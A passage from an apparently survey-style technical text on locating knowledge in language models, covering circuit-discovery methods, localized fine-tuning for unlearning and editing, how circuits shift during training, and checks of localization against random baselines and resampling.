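The scores depend little on the small circuits that researchers usually want. Since the integral gives equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, circuits with more than half the edges account for half of the score, and circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for at most a hundredth. If faithfulness stays between 0 and 1, producing useless circuits at every size below 1% would worsen a method's score by at most about 0.01. We would expect the random circuits' score of about 0.75 if circuits with up to half the edges recovered nothing and faithfulness then rose in a straight line.

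Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit for the names task, so they could check the edges directly. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edge of the true circuit above one outside it. EAP-IG scored 0.81 when blending activations and 0.71 when blending inputs, and plain EAP scored 0.73. So the method with the best average faithfulness wasn't the best at finding the edges the model was known to use.

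Later in 2025, three teams entered eight more methods in a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports no clear winner. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants and Edge Pruning, whose masks started from EAP-IG's scores. This raised CPR on names in GPT-2 small from 1.85 with EAP-IG to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples, which improved CMD on the same task from 0.03 to 0.02. But this method did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14. The organizers didn't compare computing time, and the teams left many combinations of task and model untested.

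### Circuits made of features

A circuit of heads and MLPs can show that an MLP matters without showing what it contributes. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, use smaller and more interpretable nodes. They replace the MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP's computation using a few active features at a time. Each node is one feature at one token position, ideally with a meaning such as "Texas". The edges come from gradients in a simplified copy of the model that holds the nonlinear steps fixed at their values for a particular prompt. An attribution graph therefore describes only that prompt, whereas EAP and Edge Pruning are usually used to find a circuit that works across a dataset.

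The standard factual example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and the Anthropic researchers found features for both steps. Arora and colleagues repeated the study in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ordinary neurons instead of learned features. They attributed the scores of the model's top answers to its neurons and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of the total, which left 257. They then sorted 23 of these, chosen for their especially meaningful descriptions, into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

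They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched most answers from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that the model represents the intermediate step. But the diagram is neat partly because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, left 12 others out of all their circuits, and picked the strength of each intervention separately.

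Learned features have several known gaps, which are part of the reason Arora and colleagues used neurons:

- Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into error terms, which affect the output but have no interpretation.
- Training can split one concept into several features, so a graph may show many nodes where the model has a single concept.
- A specific feature can absorb cases that belong to a general one. A feature for Texas cities might become active for Dallas while a general feature for cities stays silent, and someone reading the graph would wrongly conclude that the model wasn't treating Dallas as a city.

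Using neurons avoids the error terms, but the method still holds the nonlinear steps fixed. This includes the attention weights, so the gradients can show what a head moved to the last token but not why it attended to "Dallas".

Arora and colleagues needed two changes to the usual procedure to make neurons competitive with learned features. They scored the activations inside the MLP instead of its output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of ten and uses propagation rules like those Ernst and colleagues later adopted. RelP also outperformed the other attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement. The connections were far less sparse, and it took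 about 100,000 edges between neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.8.

### Reusing and explaining circuits

All of these methods start from scratch for every new model and task. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a graph neural network, a network that takes graphs as input, on models whose circuits are known. The network predicts the circuit for a new combination of model and task. The results are preliminary and don't show that this works better than a fresh search. The approach also needs known circuits to train on, and researchers have hardly any that they could treat as ground truth for facts in large language models.

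*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that the search for a circuit's edges is increasingly automatic, while people still do most of the work of explaining what each component does. The paper introduces a benchmark for AI agents that take over this explanatory step. For someone who wants to correct a fact, the explanation matters as much as the search, because a list of several hundred edges doesn't show which carry the city, which carry the relation, and which serve every question about a landmark.

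## Training only the located parts

A closed-form edit needs a known subject and a short new answer. Someone who wants to remove everything a model knows about writing malware, or to teach it arithmetic, usually has a set of example texts instead, and typically fine-tunes the model with them. They can use a localization result to choose which weights the training may change.

The procedure has three steps:

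1. A researcher scores the model's components on the examples and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
2. The researcher freezes all the other weights.
3. Training adjusts the unfrozen weights to minimize a loss with two parts.

For unlearning, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb E_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

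where $D_f$ is the forget set, $y_f$ is the response the model should give from now on (such as a refusal), $D_r$ is the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. To teach a task, the researcher puts the task's correct answers in the first part. Freezing means multiplying each gradient step by a mask $m$, which is 1 for the located weights and 0 for all others:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal L$$

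Freezing the other weights could protect unrelated knowledge and direct training at the stored knowledge itself, rather than at weights that merely suppress the answer. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can disturb it, so a comparison with full fine-tuning can't show that the location was right. Testing the location requires a comparison with training a random set of weights of the same size.

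### Where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested in *Mechanistic Unlearning* whether it is better to train the early MLPs that look up a subject's attributes or the later components that extract the requested attribute. They suspected that methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching, which score components by their effect on the output, give higher scores to the extraction components. Training those components might block one way of expressing a fact but leave the fact accessible in other ways.

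Their main dataset lists 1,567 athletes who play football, baseball or basketball. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport after each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so they used path patching instead, which corrupts the signal along a single route through the model. They first found the heads and MLPs that affect the answer directly, and then the MLPs that affect it through those.

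In one experiment, they trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while preserving the answers about the others. Nearly every choice of components to train worked when the test used the same wording as the training. When they rephrased the questions as multiple choice, the new answers carried over to any meaningful degree only when they had trained the lookup MLPs, with an accuracy more than 40% above the alternatives.

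In another experiment, they tried to remove the models' knowledge of which sport every basketball player plays. The table shows how often the models still gave the true answer, and their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Original wording | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 77% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20% | 85% | 61.1% |
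| Lookup MLPs | 0% | 11% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 28% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0% | 20% | 59.5% |

The two output-based methods hid the answer only in the original wording. Training the lookup MLPs and training all the weights both did much better, with a modest gap between them. Training random components removed almost nothing, although this may be due to the learning rate, which the researchers had tuned for causal tracing. A model could also get a perfect score on this test by never answering "basketball", because every athlete to be forgotten plays basketball and none of the others do. The experiment with individual athletes doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence for the lookup MLPs.

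To test whether the edits had removed the knowledge, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. After edits based on causal tracing, the models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. But in the paper's appendix, models edited by training random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or all weights relearned about as little as those edited by training the lookup MLPs. The relearning test therefore shows that causal tracing was a poor way to choose which components to edit, but it is much weaker evidence that the lookup stage is special. On CounterFact, the models recovered at most 7% after edits by any method, so the test couldn't distinguish the methods.

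After output-based edits, probes could also still decode the old sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. This was partly unavoidable, because the output-based methods had mostly selected late MLPs in Gemma-7B, and training a late layer can't change the activations of earlier ones. But the old answer was still in the residual stream, where a differently worded question could bring it out.

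The proposed explanation fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For an edit of 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, slightly more of the lookup MLPs than of the extraction MLPs, but its edits still carried over less well to multiple choice.

### Sorting components with a logic solver

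WAGLE combines a weight's effects on the forget set and the retain set into one score. CLUE, by Chen and colleagues, is meant to keep the two effects separate. It finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set with Edge Pruning, then uses noising and denoising to determine whether the inputs to each component form an AND gate or an OR gate.

Each component then gets a value of 1 if training should leave it alone and 0 if training should change it. The gates become logical clauses, which a solver tries to satisfy together with two requirements: the output of the forget circuit must be 0, and the output of the retain circuit must be 1. With $\Phi_f$ and $\Phi_r$ for the clauses of the two circuits, the complete formula is

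$$\Phi = \Phi_f \wedge \Phi_r \wedge \neg\,\text{out}_f \wedge \text{out}_r$$

Suppose the unwanted knowledge needs both $A$ and $B$, while the ability to be kept needs only one of them. There are then two gates, $\text{out}_f = A \text{ AND } B$ and $\text{out}_r = A \text{ OR } B$, and four possible assignments:

| $A$ | $B$ | Forget circuit | Retain circuit | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
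| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No, the knowledge remains |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, the ability is lost |

The solver can label $B$ as a component to forget and $A$ as one to retain, or the reverse. Nothing in the two circuits favours either solution, so in a case like this the label doesn't identify where the knowledge is.

Suppose the gates are $\text{out}_f = A \text{ OR } B$ and $\text{out}_r = B \text{ AND } C$. Removing the knowledge requires $A = 0$ and $B = 0$, but keeping the ability requires $B = 1$ and $C = 1$. $A$ is therefore a forget component, $C$ is a retain component, and $B$ is a conflict component because no value of $B$ meets both requirements.

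Completely removing the effect of an ADDER gate requires changing every input, and keeping its full effect requires leaving every input alone. CLUE therefore treats it as an OR gate in the forget circuit and an AND gate in the retain circuit. This is the strictest reading in both cases, so we expect it to make conflicts more common.

Training first updates the forget components for one pass through the data, using only the forget loss. It then updates the conflict components for five passes, using both losses, and everything else stays frozen.

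### How local were the located parts?

Chen and colleagues compared CLUE with other ways of choosing weights on three unlearning tasks. In one, they tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta. The retain set was one of four narrow tasks: resolving pronouns, classifying sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and evaluating logical expressions. Each score in the table is the average over these four choices.

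| Method | Parameters changed | Wrong answers on hazardous questions | Accuracy on the retained task | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| MEMIT | 76% | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| DEPN | 79% | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| WAGLE | 90% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| CLUE | 58% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

CLUE has the best average in every column and changes the fewest parameters, but it still changes 55% to 58% of them across the three unlearning tasks, which isn't a narrow location. The other localization methods change 74% to 90%. The versions of MEMIT and DEPN in this comparison are also much broader than the originals. The original MEMIT changed only a few matrices, and the original DEPN changed only a few hundred neurons.

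General ability fell sharply with every method. Even CLUE lost almost a third of its accuracy on the other tasks. When the retain set contained only sentiment classification, its accuracy on MMLU fell to 24%, about the same as guessing among four options. The narrow retain sets probably caused much of this loss. When the retain set combined seven or more tasks, general accuracy was at least as high as with MMLU itself as the retain set.

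The scores on the retained task are hard to interpret as preservation because they partly measure how well the model learned the task during unlearning. The second part of CLUE's loss trains the model on that task for five passes. When the task was pronoun resolution, accuracy rose from 73% to 99%.

In the September 2025 version of the paper, CLUE stays ahead of the other methods when each may change the same share of the parameters, from 10% to 90%. In a separate test, unfreezing all the weights in the second stage lowered accuracy on the retained task by 0.26 and on other tasks by 0.05. CLUE's selection is therefore better than those of its competitors and better than no selection. However, the paper doesn't compare it with a random subset of the same size, and the two-stage training may account for some of CLUE's advantage.

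### When the location is known exactly

Lee and colleagues ran the comparison with random weights for three other methods. They tried to make two models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. For each method, they trained only the 10% of MLP neurons' value vectors that the method selected.

They also changed the way of scoring. Stronger unlearning usually does more damage, so a comparison at one arbitrary point can favour whichever method was gentler. To avoid this, they blended the weights of the original model $\theta_o$ and the unlearned model $\theta_u$,

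$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

and moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which produced a series of models with more and more forgetting. At each step they measured how much of an answer the model had to see before it could complete the rest correctly. If it needs about three tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is about 0.7. A good method lowers this for the forget set while keeping it high for the retain set, and the area under the resulting curve summarizes the trade-off. Their second measure, forget quality, records how well the model has forgotten at the point where its general utility has dropped to 95% of the original. Higher is better for both, so a forget quality closer to zero is better.

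| Value vectors chosen by | LLaMA3.1-8B: area | LLaMA3.1-8B: forget quality | OLMo2-7B: area | OLMo2-7B: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation size | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The first of the three methods looks for strongly active neurons, while MemFlex compares the gradients on the two datasets. All three did worse than random selection on both measures, although WAGLE's deficit in area on the LLaMA model was smaller than the variation between random draws. WAGLE normally scores individual weights, so the researchers tested it in that form too. The areas were almost equal, at 0.532 for WAGLE and 0.536 for random weights, but random weights had the better forget quality, at −11.40 compared with −13.54. This conflicts with Jia and colleagues'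 finding that a random mask preserved much less knowledge than WAGLE's. The difference in scoring may explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that it does.

These methods might simply have found the wrong weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew the right ones:

1. They trained a model on the retain set only. This model has never seen the facts to be forgotten, so it shows what perfect unlearning would produce.
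2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set. Whatever the model learned from the forget set must then be in these vectors.
3. They tried to unlearn the forget set again, training either the same vectors or a different 10% chosen at random.

They repeated this with four unlearning methods, two models and both measures, which gives 16 comparisons. Training the correct vectors did better in nine and training the wrong ones did better in seven, about what we would expect by chance. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the lowest p-value was 0.31. Five random seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a large one would have been visible.

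The loss depends only on the model's final output, so it might have been too indirect to exploit a correct location. The researchers therefore also trained the MLP outputs at every layer to match those of the model never trained on the forget set. Training the wrong vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as training the right ones. The researchers conclude that there is no unique set of parameters to change, which agrees with what Hase and Bansal found for edits.

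Knowledge from ordinary training may be less neatly confined than the knowledge planted in this test. The planted region was also large and scattered over the whole model, so the test can't rule out that training only the located parts has an advantage when the knowledge sits in a few neighbouring layers.

The result is compatible with the better evidence for the lookup MLPs, because the two studies define success differently. When training changes only the wrong vectors, the vectors that hold the planted facts stay unchanged, and other parts of the model learn to cancel their effect. By Lee and colleagues' measures, this counts as forgetting. Rewording or relearning might undo it, but they tested neither. Changing any of many sets of weights may be enough to stop the model from giving an answer in normal use, but there is more reason to change the weights that hold the knowledge if an attacker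 could retrain the model.

If location affects collateral damage so little, how the model organizes its knowledge may matter more. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this with six small language models trained on Wikipedia. For part of the training, they let biology articles change only a small set of weights and trained the rest of the model to work without those weights. The longer they did this, the more distinct the model's representations of biology became from those of other topics.

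They then removed biology from all six models with three ordinary unlearning methods, none of which used information about how the models had been trained. For the same amount of forgetting, two methods did about four times less damage to other topics in the most separated models than in the least separated one. With the third method, the damage was only about 1.3 times less, and the results overlapped. The special training may have changed other properties too, but the experiment supports the idea behind CLUE's conflict components, that shared structure makes clean removal harder.

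### Circuits move during training

CLUE's results give reason to doubt locations found before training. With sentiment classification as the retained task, the share of conflict components in the model fell from 44% to 28% after it unlearned cybersecurity, while the share of forget components rose from 4% to 9%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two circuits separated. It also means that the locations used to choose the weights no longer described the model after training, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

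Several of the same researchers studied this in *Navigating by Old Maps*. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on various tasks and extracted circuits repeatedly during training. They scored whole weight matrices, including two in each MLP. The simplest of their three measures is stability, the agreement between circuits from two random samples of the data.

Circuit distance measures how much the circuit has changed between two states of the weights, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. For each connection $e$, let $I(e)$ be the absolute change in the output when the researchers patch that connection. Then

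$$CD = \sum_{e}\big|I_\theta(e) - I_{\theta'}(e)\big|$$

which they scale by the largest range of effects observed. They describe a large distance as migration to new components, but the formula also counts changes in strength. Suppose three connections have effects of 3, 2 and 1. If training doubles all of them, the distance is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, although the same connections matter in the same order. If training reverses the order to 1, 2 and 3, the distance is only 4.

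Circuit conflict applies CLUE's logic to a task being trained and a task to be kept, and is the size of the smallest set of clauses that can't all be true. In the example where $B$ had no acceptable value, four clauses are enough for a contradiction. The clauses $\neg\,\text{out}_f$ and $(\neg B \vee \text{out}_f)$ force $B$ to be 0, while $\text{out}_r$ and $(B \vee \neg\,\text{out}_r)$ force it to be 1. If the definition is read literally, a second, separate conflict wouldn't raise the measure, so it's a doubtful guide to how much two tasks interfere.

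The researchers expected tasks that depend on attention to behave differently from tasks that depend on stored facts. They tested two tasks of each kind in Mistral-7B, fine-tuning all the weights while preserving performance on school science questions. The distances are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLPs | Stability, attention | Stability, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
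| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Circuits changed in every case, more in attention than in MLPs, and less for facts than for the two skills. They changed even when the model had answered every training example correctly from the start. Adding tasks to preserve made the circuits change more, while using 200 times as much data hardly affected how much they changed.

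The gap between attention and MLPs may arise partly because more attention connections are counted. Mistral-7B has 32 layers and therefore only 64 of the MLP matrices that the paper scores, while the largest located sets contain 4,000 components, so nearly all of those must belong to attention. The paper describes no adjustment for the number of connections, and without one, attention would tend to get a larger sum even if each of its connections changed no more than those of the MLPs. The gap was also reversed on a task about choosing "he" or "she", where the MLPs had the larger distance, at 0.95 compared with 0.89. The stability scores aren't inflated by the number of connections and also favour the MLPs, but they measure agreement between samples, not stability during training.

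### Located parts against random ones

If circuits move, freezing everything outside the current circuit may freeze components the model would later need. Chen and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by training 800 located components, 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices, or the whole model. Both restricted versions did better than full fine-tuning, but they did not differ substantially from each other. The researchers suggest that training fewer parameters makes optimization easier.

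The result was much the same for sets of 500 to 4,000 components. Accuracy on arithmetic ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 with located components and from 0.72 to 0.75 with random ones. Accuracy on the science questions ranged from 0.24 to 0.27 with either. Those questions have four options, so guessing would give 0.25, and the experiment therefore can't show whether choosing the right components protects other abilities. The paper puts the best size at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but a set that large includes nearly 80% of the model's components.

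For unlearning, the researchers compared hazardous biological knowledge with the skill of continuing a repeated sequence:

| Target | Weights trained | Wrong answers on the target | Accuracy on the retained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Repeated sequences | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

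On repeated sequences, training the located components beat training random ones by less than a percentage point in both forgetting and retention. On biology, it was ahead by 2.0 points in forgetting and 1.6 in retention, though full fine-tuning retained slightly more. The paper reports that results were close across five random seeds but gives no margin of error for these figures, so gaps this small are difficult to judge.

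On knowledge tasks, a location found before training remains useful if the MLP circuits stay roughly where they were. Chen and colleagues call localization's success on these tasks an illusion because it depends on this condition, but the advantage is real when the condition holds, as it does for someone who wants to remove facts. The stronger objection is that the advantage is small, and that Lee and colleagues found none when they tested other methods on facts about fictional authors.

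### Do gradients foresee what training will change?

The paper's appendix compares gradient, intervention and circuit methods and concludes that gradients are better at identifying components that will matter after training. The next table lists the arithmetic results by circuit distance. The ACDC figures come from a separate comparison in the same paper.

| Method | How it scores components | Distance | Accuracy on the retained task |
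|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE with EAP | Gradient estimates of patching effects | 1.27 | 0.26 |
| DEPN | Gradients along a path from zero | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| WAGLE | Gradients of two losses | 1.31 | 0.25 |
| ACDC | Removing connections one at a time | 1.42 | 0.22 |
| CLUE with Edge Pruning | Learned masks | 1.55 | 0.25 |

CLUE with EAP is a circuit method, but its distance is close to those of the gradient methods and far from that of the other version of CLUE. Any real divide seems to be between methods that rank components by gradients and the rest, regardless of what they output. Even this grouping is imprecise, because Edge Pruning also uses gradient descent, to learn its masks. Knowledge Neurons uses integrated gradients, but its stability (0.72) and retained accuracy (0.23) are close to those of MEMIT (0.74 and 0.22), which uses causal tracing. These two methods edit the model directly while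 the others fine-tune it, so their scores may reflect how they change the weights.

The differences are also too small to support a strong conclusion. Retained accuracy is again at about chance, and the three circuit methods reached between 0.71 and 0.74 on arithmetic itself. On the task with "he" and "she", EAP again had the smallest distance, but ACDC gave more stable circuits and Edge Pruning retained more accuracy.

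The paper's explanation is that gradient scores line up with gradient descent, which changes the weights. If so, WAGLE should have the clearest advantage, since it uses the gradients of the training losses with respect to the weights. DEPN and EAP use gradients with respect to activations, which don't directly show how a weight will move. But WAGLE has a slightly larger distance than the other two. A gradient also predicts only the next step of training, and AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales the steps, so a weight with a large gradient doesn't necessarily move far.

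Random selection provides a more direct check. In the experiments with sets of different sizes, training random components on arithmetic produced distances between 1.21 and 1.41, a range that includes the gradient methods' 1.27 to 1.31. A small distance therefore shows only that the circuit changed less during training, not that the method picked the components that would matter afterwards.

To test foresight properly, a researcher could fine-tune the whole model, extract the circuit at the end, and check how many of its components each method had identified at the start. Chen and colleagues had such circuits but don't report this comparison. Instead, they trained only the components of the later circuit, starting again from the original model. On arithmetic, this gave clearly better accuracy than training the initial circuit, both on the new task and on the retained one. The result supports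 their argument that the initial circuit omits useful components, but the method isn't practical as it stands, because finding the later circuit requires the full fine-tuning that localization was supposed to avoid.

Even the right components, found after training, may not be enough. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, fine-tuned small Pythia models on subjects such as biomedicine and then copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original one. On two of the three subjects tested in the 410-million-parameter model, copying five heads or MLPs recovered more than 90% of the improvement in the likelihood of the correct answers. Whether training a few components can achieve the same is a separate matter, which Asiaee describes with a bound on the error $\mathcal R$:

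$$\mathcal R(\text{locally trained}) \le \mathcal R(\text{fully trained}) + L\,(\delta + \varepsilon)$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the outputs of the fully trained model and those of the original model with the copied activations, $\varepsilon$ measures how closely local training can imitate the copying, and $L$ is a constant that depends on the loss. A good location makes $\delta$ small but does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$, because the chosen weights may be unable to produce the copied activations. When Asiaee trained small add-on modules at different places in the model, all with the same number of parameters, location alone did not determine their performance.

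## Checking whether the located parts are the right ones

A localization method always produces a ranking. A researcher who asks for the 20 neurons most responsible for a model's knowledge of the Space Needle's location will get 20 neurons, even if the model spreads that fact over thousands. It makes sense to start with the easiest check of whether the list means anything.

### A random set of the same size and type

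The located components should have a larger effect than components chosen at random. A fair comparison uses random sets with the same number of components, of the same type and from the same layers. If all 20 located neurons are in late layers, for example, random neurons from the whole model may have less effect because most of them are in earlier layers. The comparison also needs several random sets. Even with 19 sets, a method no better than chance would beat all of them once in 20 tries on average.

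The check fails if random components do about as well as the located ones. This happened in several of the fine-tuning experiments, but fine-tuning is a lenient test because training can change an answer from many places in the model. Switching components off can change an answer from fewer places, so when it works, it is better evidence that the location is right.

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used deletion to compare five localization methods. They collected texts that models had memorized almost word for word, such as poems, software licenses and contact details. They found 505 in each of two Pythia models and 105 in GPT-2 XL. For each text, they ranked the MLP neurons with each method, zeroed the top 0.5% in every layer except the first, and measured how many of the text's tokens the model still predicted correctly.

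Two of the methods score neurons by integrated gradients and by activation size. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and records how much worse the model predicts the text. Slimming and Hard Concrete come from research on shrinking networks. They learn a mask over all the neurons at once, which has to preserve the text while using as few neurons as possible. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, which predicted nearly every token correctly before the deletion:

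| Neurons chosen by | Accuracy lost on the target text | Accuracy lost on other memorized texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activation size | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every method passes this check easily. Zero-Out measures the exact effect of removing each neuron on its own, but removing its top neurons together does less damage than removing those chosen by the learned masks. Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they are learned for many neurons at once.

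However, beating chance is a weak test. In GPT-2 XL, 0.5% of the neurons is 32 in each of 47 layers, or about 1,500 in total. Even without the best 1,500, the model predicted more than 40% of the tokens correctly, although some would be easy to guess without having memorized the text.

### New wordings and other facts

To check that a location belongs to a fact rather than a phrase, a researcher can use some wordings for the search and keep the others for the test. The location fails this check if the model loses the answer for the wordings used in the search but still gives it for the others. Chen and colleagues saw this failure in *Knowledge Localization* when they erased the neurons found for a single wording. Researchers can't run this check on the memorized texts because each has only one wording. Chang and colleagues distinguish memorizing a passage from knowing a fact, so their results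 may not apply to facts.

The next check is whether switching off the located neurons damages anything else the model can do. Suppose the model no longer outputs Seattle as the Space Needle's city. If it also gets the tower's height wrong, the neurons probably handle the Space Needle in general. If it gets the Eiffel Tower's city wrong, they probably handle the relation between landmarks and their cities. If it gets worse at predicting ordinary text, they do something more basic. A researcher who tests only ordinary text would miss the first two problems.

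In the deletion test, the average damage to other texts was small in GPT-2 XL, but it was larger among similar texts. When Chang and colleagues removed the neurons for one mailing address, the model also forgot much of other addresses. Removing the neurons for one quotation from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible also damaged the model's memory of other quotations from these sources. The method may have failed to find the neurons specific to one address, or the model may use the same neurons for several addresses, in which case no method could find a set specific to one.

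Integrated gradients did the least damage to other texts, but it also removed less of the target. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 0.5% of the neurons, chosen by integrated gradients, lowered the score by 32.3 points on the target and 4.9 on other texts. Switching off only 0.1%, chosen by Hard Concrete, lowered it by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other texts. At this similar level of forgetting, the two methods are about equally selective, and Hard Concrete needs a fifth as many neurons.

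### New samples and new settings

A location should also change little when a researcher repeats the search with new examples or slightly different settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for circuits found with edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: completing sentences with the right name, making verbs agree with nouns, and naming a later year.

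They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, they have 128 distinct edges in total, and the index is 72/128, or about 0.56. The table shows the averages for EAP-IG and how many edges two 100-edge circuits would share at each level of overlap. The circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

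| What changed between searches | Overlap | Shared edges out of 100 | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.561 | 72 | 0.440 |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 88 | 0.300 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 89 | 0.150 |

Bootstrapping, or redrawing examples with repeats, is supposed to imitate drawing a new sample of the same size, so we would expect the first two rows to be similar. The large gap between them suggests that something besides sampling noise differed. The last row is also not fully comparable, since the researchers didn't reword the grammar prompts.

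Part of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, it varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. EAP's estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation above the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean for the exact effects and 10% for EAP's estimates. But a circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out, so even a small error can change the result for edges near the cutoff.

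In some cases, settings mattered more than samples. The next table shows five circuits for the task with years in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The reference circuit is the most typical of seven, and the numbers of shared edges were calculated from the reported overlaps.

| Method | How it combines scores across prompts | Replacement activation | Edges | Shared with the reference | Circuit error |
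|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs (reference) | Sum | Average | 28 | 28 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Sum | From a corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | From a corrupted prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | Sum | From a corrupted prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | Median | From a corrupted prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.20 |

The circuits reproduce the model's answers about equally well, so we can't use their error to decide which one is right. The low overlaps partly reflect differences in size, and the 16-edge circuit lies entirely inside the reference, but most edges in the last two circuits lie outside it. The overlaps were also low on the task with names, but those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on about 70% or more of prompts, so we can infer little from their instability about circuits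 that work.

The researchers also found different circuits in GPT-2 small when they varied the strength of the noise used to corrupt prompts, and the overlaps varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Anyone who reports a circuit found with noise should therefore give the amplitude and, ideally, results for several other amplitudes.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average in their experiments is well below that. However, none of their tasks involved recalling facts, and the overlap index counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core of important edges when minor edges vary between samples.

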